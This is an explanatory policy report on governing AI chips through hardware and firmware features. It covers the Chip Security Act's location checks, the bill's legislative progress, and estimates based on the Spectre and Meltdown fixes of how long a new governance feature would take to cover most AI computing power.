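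Location checks have limited precision. Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, compared with the roughly 50 miles that the Center for AI Safety suggests. Either is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China in the Johor example, but not to reveal that a chip had moved from an approved company to a forbidden one in the same city. The checks also can't detect a Chinese company that rents a properly located chip over the internet, which lawmakers are trying to address in a separate bill.

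CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets its four criteria. The bill is more permissive in that it accepts company attestations. These are probably closest to the inventory tools that CSET found insufficiently secure, though the bill requires the attesting company to keep continuous control of the chips.

The aim is to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise did not expect any of this to end smuggling. A check that some owners can defeat still serves that aim, because if a group of chips stops replying a month after delivery, BIS knows where to send an inspector. The same check would be a poor basis for strictly limiting who can train a powerful AI model, because a single large group of undetected chips could matter a great deal.

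### The bill in December 2026

The Chip Security Act has not become law. Its supporters are trying to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 Senate leaders were preparing to add it and two other chip export bills to their version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. By late August the Senate version included all three, and conservative groups were pressing House leaders to accept them (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026).

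On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval the measures needed to go into the defence package, and that Congress might publish the text within days. Both chambers would still have to pass it. Passage looks likely, but the details could change before then. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to strip a related measure from that year's defence bill.

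If the president signed Huizenga's version on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress by 29 July 2027, publish draft rules by 27 September and have its first requirement in force by the end of 2027. The first stronger mechanisms could follow as late as the end of 2030. The original 180-day deadline would have fallen on 29 June 2027.

Lawmaking on location checks has so far taken longer than the engineering. By early December the bill had been before Congress for 19 months, three times as long as the best-case IAPS estimate for putting the checks into practice, and Nvidia had released its own software in the meantime.

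Foster is already planning a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip. The chip could not connect until someone had verified the licence. This is much closer to the expiring licences Petrie proposed, and to the kind of control that Nvidia opposed in 2025 and the drafters of the Chip Security Act left out.

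## What the precedent implies for an urgent governance feature

Suppose a government decided on 5 December 2026 that AI chips needed a new governance feature, and chip makers started work that day as urgently as Intel, AMD and Arm did in June 2017. At the same pace, they would release firmware in July 2027 and have a reliable version by September or October. The first chips with the feature built into their circuits would go on sale between March 2028 and January 2029.

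No governance paper seems to have used Spectre and Meltdown to estimate dates in this way, so these dates are an extrapolation from one case, not a published forecast. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites both flaws, but as evidence that chip makers trade security for speed. The closest published calculation is Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years, which is based on design times and the working lives of chips.

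The dates are optimistic because the chip makers in 2017 could begin as soon as they had read Google's report. A government would first have to write a rule, and the Chip Security Act would allow a year for that. The early end of the silicon range is also optimistic because it is based on Whiskey Lake, which at first fixed only Meltdown.

### How long until most computing power has the feature

Most of the world's AI computing power will have the feature only once the new chips provide more of that power than the old ones do. A new chip's launch date is a poor guide to when that will happen.

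Suppose total computing power doubles every *T* months, makers sell only chips with the feature from some date on, and nobody retires old chips. The old chips' share of computing power then shrinks only because the total grows, and the new chips' share *t* months after that date is 1 − 2<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>.

Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate suggests a *T* of nine months, but it measures the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, not of all the chips in existence. The two grow at the same rate only if sales have grown steadily for a long time, and quarterly sales grew much faster in 2023, by roughly sixfold. The difference is small, however. In November, Epoch AI estimated that total capacity had grown 2.6-fold over a year, which means it doubled every 8.7 months.

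With *T* at nine months, the new chips would have half of all computing power nine months after launch and three quarters after 18 months. Adding the lead times from 2017 to 2019 gives this timetable:

| Milestone | Months after the decision | For a decision on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First firmware release | 7 | July 2027 |
| Reliable firmware | 9–10 | September–October 2027 |
| First new chips on sale | 15–25 | March 2028–January 2029 |
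| New chips have half of all computing power | 24–34 | December 2028–October 2029 |
| New chips have three quarters | 33–43 | September 2029–July 2030 |

The last two rows assume that every maker switches completely on the first day, which is too optimistic. Intel sold chips without silicon fixes alongside its first fixed ones, and Nvidia moved gradually from its Ampere generation to Hopper in 2022 and 2023. In Epoch AI's sales estimates, Hopper chips made up about 8% of the computing power Nvidia sold in their first quarter, 42% in the second, 70% in the third and 87% in the fourth, and did not pass 95% until the sixth. If the whole market switched to chips with a governance feature at that pace, those chips would take about 16 months to reach half of all computing power and 25 months to reach three quarters. That adds seven months to each of the last two rows.

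The number of companies that take part also matters. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of total AI computing power. If only Nvidia added the feature and accounted for 60% of sales, the feature would take 23 months from launch to reach half of the total, even if Nvidia switched overnight, and it could never reach three quarters.

The result is even more sensitive to growth, which nobody can predict with confidence several years ahead. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

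| Growth after the new chips launch | Months to half | Months to three quarters | Months to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months, the average since 2022 in an earlier estimate | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| Doubling every 9 months | 9 | 18 | 30 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 18 | 36 | 60 |
| Sales stop growing and stay level | 13 | 39 | 117 |

The other assumptions matter less. Owners will retire some old chips, which would slightly raise the new chips' share. Epoch AI's shipment database, *AI Chip Sales*, also leaves out retirements, on the grounds that two years of shipments would make up most of the total even if chips lasted forever. The formula gives 84% for that share. Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes about three months between sale and use, which would make the last two dates later by the same amount.

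### The old chips do not go away

Chip makers will keep selling the old design while engineers work on its replacement, so there will be far more old chips by the time the new ones arrive. The new chips will then lower the old chips' share of the total without reducing their number.

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the amount that one Nvidia H100 provides according to its specifications. By the end of 2025, makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. If that total doubles every nine months, it would reach about 47 million in early December 2026, 150 million by March 2028 and 320 million by January 2029. None of the chips in those totals would have the feature in their circuits.

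So when the new chips made up three quarters of all computing power, the old chips would still provide three to seven times as much as exists today. Even the lower figure is nearly 90 times the roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used for all its research, training and services at the end of 2025.

Every nine months of extra design time doubles the stock of chips without the feature. A delay before launch is therefore more harmful than the same delay in 2018, when the processor market was growing much more slowly. The growing stock also makes firmware more important than the word "stop-gap" suggests, because firmware and a device fitted beside the chip are the only measures in the timetable that would reach those older chips.

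### Why a governance feature could take longer

In 2017 the engineers were repairing a fault, and they could test a fix by running the attack on a patched machine and checking that it failed. A limit on AI training has no such test until someone decides what the limit is and which calculations count towards it. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors could verify a limit perfectly, a separate analysis would have to show that the limit dealt with the danger it was meant to address.

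The right limit will also change. The computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that rate, if engineers fixed a limit in the circuits at the start of a 25-month project, it would be about 18 times tighter, relative to the largest models, by the time the chips went on sale. They would do better to put the limit in firmware, where the chipmaker could update it.

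However, much of what a training limit needs is already on the chip. Ansari, drawing on work by the research organisation RAND, notes that the H100 has counters for its operations, memory accesses, power use and data exchanged with other chips. A maker could add logic that compares a count with the maximum in a licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest of three metering designs but the weakest against a hostile owner, because Nvidia intended the counters for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware.

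Intel's controls over branch prediction are an encouraging precedent. They were new functions, and Intel added them through microcode to circuits it had not designed for that purpose. A governance feature therefore does not have to take years longer because it is new, provided the government knows what it wants the feature to do, which it could work out before any emergency.

The owners' incentives are a more serious difference. In 2018 owners sometimes declined a patch or later switched it off, but few had a reason to resist it. Some buyers of AI chips already break the law to get them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. The US Justice Department had broken up the network by December 2025. Epoch AI found a larger discrepancy in trade data for 2024 and 2025, in which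 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Law-abiding companies can object too. At the National Academies workshop, Galen Hunt of Microsoft described a plan to make chips for internet-connected appliances disconnect automatically after 10 years. Vendors disliked the idea and Microsoft dropped it, although it kept the right to disconnect a vendor's devices if it found a vulnerability in them. Owners of AI chips would presumably object even more to a government-controlled expiry date.

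Most owners would probably still install compulsory firmware, even if they had lobbied hard against it. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Large American companies have too much to lose from openly defying an American rule. Resistance would therefore do little to delay the first release. It would mainly delay the feature on the chips that worry the government most, and it would force engineers to make the feature harder to defeat, which is the slow part of the work in CNAS's estimate for new silicon.

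An international agreement would add another problem, because each side would have to trust chips from the other side's suppliers. In 2018, Intel's customers installed microcode they could not read, but rival governments would want to inspect the design and confirm that the finished chips matched it. Confirming the match would mean comparing a scan of a chip with the code that describes it, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

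The record of existing security hardware is not reassuring. One expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every hardware security module (a part of a chip reserved for security functions) they got hold of. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop defeated a security component that Intel had gotten certified to a high standard. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's roots of trust and confidential-computing features, which are supposed to keep data private even from a machine's operator.

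None of this need delay a domestic rule or an export control, because neither requires a rival's trust. Even a treaty could start with simpler measures. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work need relatively little preparation. Governments could then attach power sensors or network monitors to existing servers while they developed better chips. The industry responded to Spectre in roughly the same way, using the layers it could change quickly and leaving the circuits for later.

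### What a mistake would cost

Intel's first microcode update for Spectre made some computers restart without warning, and many owners went back to the old firmware. A licensing feature might not allow that, because the safeguard that stops an owner from removing the feature by reinstalling old firmware would also stop an honest owner from undoing a faulty update. The owner would have to wait for the maker to sign a corrected version. In 2018 Intel released its first corrected microcode 16 days after calling for a halt to deployment, and the corrected microcode for Haswell and Broadwell processors after 37 days.

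Those weeks would be expensive, because a data centre with 100,000 H100s contains $3 billion worth of chips at the $30,000 price that Baker and colleagues use. If the error were in the circuits, waiting would not help, because makers usually cannot correct such flaws after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and those chips would account for less than a tenth of the computing power now in existence.

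A government could reduce this risk by having the feature only report problems for the first few months, before letting it stop anything. Baker and colleagues suggest a more permanent version, in which a country authorises its own chips through a small, known group of machines and the other side monitors those machines' communications. The other side would see every licence but could not refuse one, so its mistakes could not shut down a data centre. This would suit a treaty better than an emergency, because a government that wanted the power to stop a dangerous training run next month would not want to spend the first three months only monitoring.

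### Why it could be quicker

The AI chip industry is much more concentrated than the computer industry was in 2018. Intel had to prepare microcode for about nine years of processors, and OEMs then adapted it for hundreds of motherboards. The five chip designers in Epoch AI's database (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of AI computing power.

Huawei would have no reason to cooperate with an American rule, but its absence would barely affect the global share. Venkat Somala of Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's absence would matter much more if the aim were to limit what a Chinese developer could do, since the developer could buy from Huawei.

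The market may also become less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Ansari warns that a few manufacturers may control the supply for only about as long as the more difficult features take to develop. A government that waited for an emergency might have to persuade more companies.

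Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. At the end of 2025, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and Meta about a tenth. Unlike most PC owners in 2018, companies of that size have staff who can test firmware and install it on thousands of machines. Firmware updates were slow to get from maker to owner in 2018, but they could reach a large share of the world's AI computing power within weeks.

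It would not shrink for everyone. Epoch AI's best guess is that the five AI developers with the most computing power had access to less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest was spread among smaller developers, other kinds of AI and many cloud customers. Large buyers can also bargain, and a chip maker would take a request from one of them for a later date seriously.

Frequent new products are another advantage, because they give engineers more chances to add a feature to an unfinished design, as Intel did with Cascade Lake. AI chips change quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that one new model, the B300, had come to account for most of the computing power Nvidia sold.

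But the timing of the decision matters as much as the frequency of launches. Nvidia has already started shipping Rubin, its next generation, so a decision in December 2026 would come too late for the first Rubin chips. Engineers would have to revise Rubin or wait for its successor. Outsiders cannot tell whether the successor's design can still be changed. If a government asked Nvidia now, in confidence, it would at least know which launch it could aim for.

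AI chips also have signed firmware, but this is less of an advantage over 2018 than it appears, because Intel already had signed microcode and seven months would have been impossible without it. One difference, according to Petrie and Aarne, is that several companies supply parts with their own firmware for each AI board, so a government might be able to use one of those parts if the main chip designer refused to help.

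The signature checks themselves may not be strong enough. Researchers have defeated the secure start-up process at companies including Nvidia. Baker and colleagues also note that Nvidia's chips handle security in a processor that has other duties, although most of the experts they interviewed on the subject preferred a separate module. Security can improve, since published methods for breaking into iPhones now work only on phones with software several years out of date, but this took Apple about a decade of attacks and repairs.

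How much these differences matter depends on the feature. For a location check on chips that belong to cooperative companies, the advantages apply almost in full and the obstacles hardly at all, so seven months looks like a cautious estimate once a rule exists. For a usage limit in firmware, the nine or ten months that reliable microcode took is more realistic, plus time to agree on the limit. Petrie thought firmware licensing was possible within a year, which is about the same. For a limit that has to withstand a determined government, every obstacle applies and the existing firmware is little help, so the 15 months that Intel took to fix Meltdown in silicon is closer to a minimum than a forecast.

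### Whether AI tools will shorten the wait

The lead times from 2017 to 2019 come from a period when people did nearly all the design work, but that is changing quickly. *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that AI is cutting chip design cycles from 18–24 months to less than a year. In one of its examples, OpenAI worked with Broadcom to develop Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, which reached tape-out in about nine months.

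OpenAI's models have also improved another company's chips. 快科技's *AI造芯真能成！一年的活5个月干完* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, says the models rewrote some of the code that defines the circuits of AMD's flagship graphics chip. The changes improved a combined measure of power use, performance and area by up to 14%, even though AMD's engineers had spent years refining the design. AMD has included some of the changes in a chip design it recently sent for manufacture. OpenAI says the project completed about a year of engineering work in less than five months.

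This result is impressive, and AMD's decision to manufacture the new circuits is better evidence than a benchmark score. But the task suited automation unusually well, because the new circuits had to behave exactly like the old ones and software from Synopsys, a maker of chip design tools, could check that they did. A governance feature deliberately changes the chip's behaviour, so engineers would have to specify the new behaviour and then test how it responds to attacks.

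Testing is getting faster too, though the figures come from companies that sell the technology. Synopsys claims that its autonomous agent can produce verified circuit code up to 50 times faster, according to Futurum Group's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*. Downing's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (2026) reports that the company plans to make seven specialised agents generally available by the end of 2026. Nvidia's new Vera processors offer a smaller gain, running two widely used checking tools 1.5 times faster, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026).

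Most of this work checks that a circuit does what its designers intended. Meltdown and Spectre got through such checks because the designers had not thought of these attacks. Research on automated security repair is moving closer to the problem vendors faced in 2018. *From Silicon to Boot Code* (2026) extends automated program repair to security workarounds in firmware. If tools like that mature, they could save time in developing firmware fixes, which is where Intel had trouble. Attackers can use AI as well, so a feature that reached the market sooner might also face a serious attack sooner.

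Full automation of chip design is still some way off. In March 2026 Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, described the dream of asking an AI model for a new graphics chip and going skiing for a couple of days while it did the work, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. The chip would still have to be manufactured and tested. Whiskey Lake took 15 months, probably about eight for design and seven for manufacturing and testing. If AI halved only the design time, the first chips would arrive after 11 months instead of 15.

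Those four months would matter because, if computing power doubles every nine months, the amount without the feature would be about a quarter smaller on the day the new chips went on sale. But cheaper design also makes it easier for more companies to develop their own chips, as OpenAI has done with Jalapeño. Each of these companies would also have to add the feature before it covered the market.
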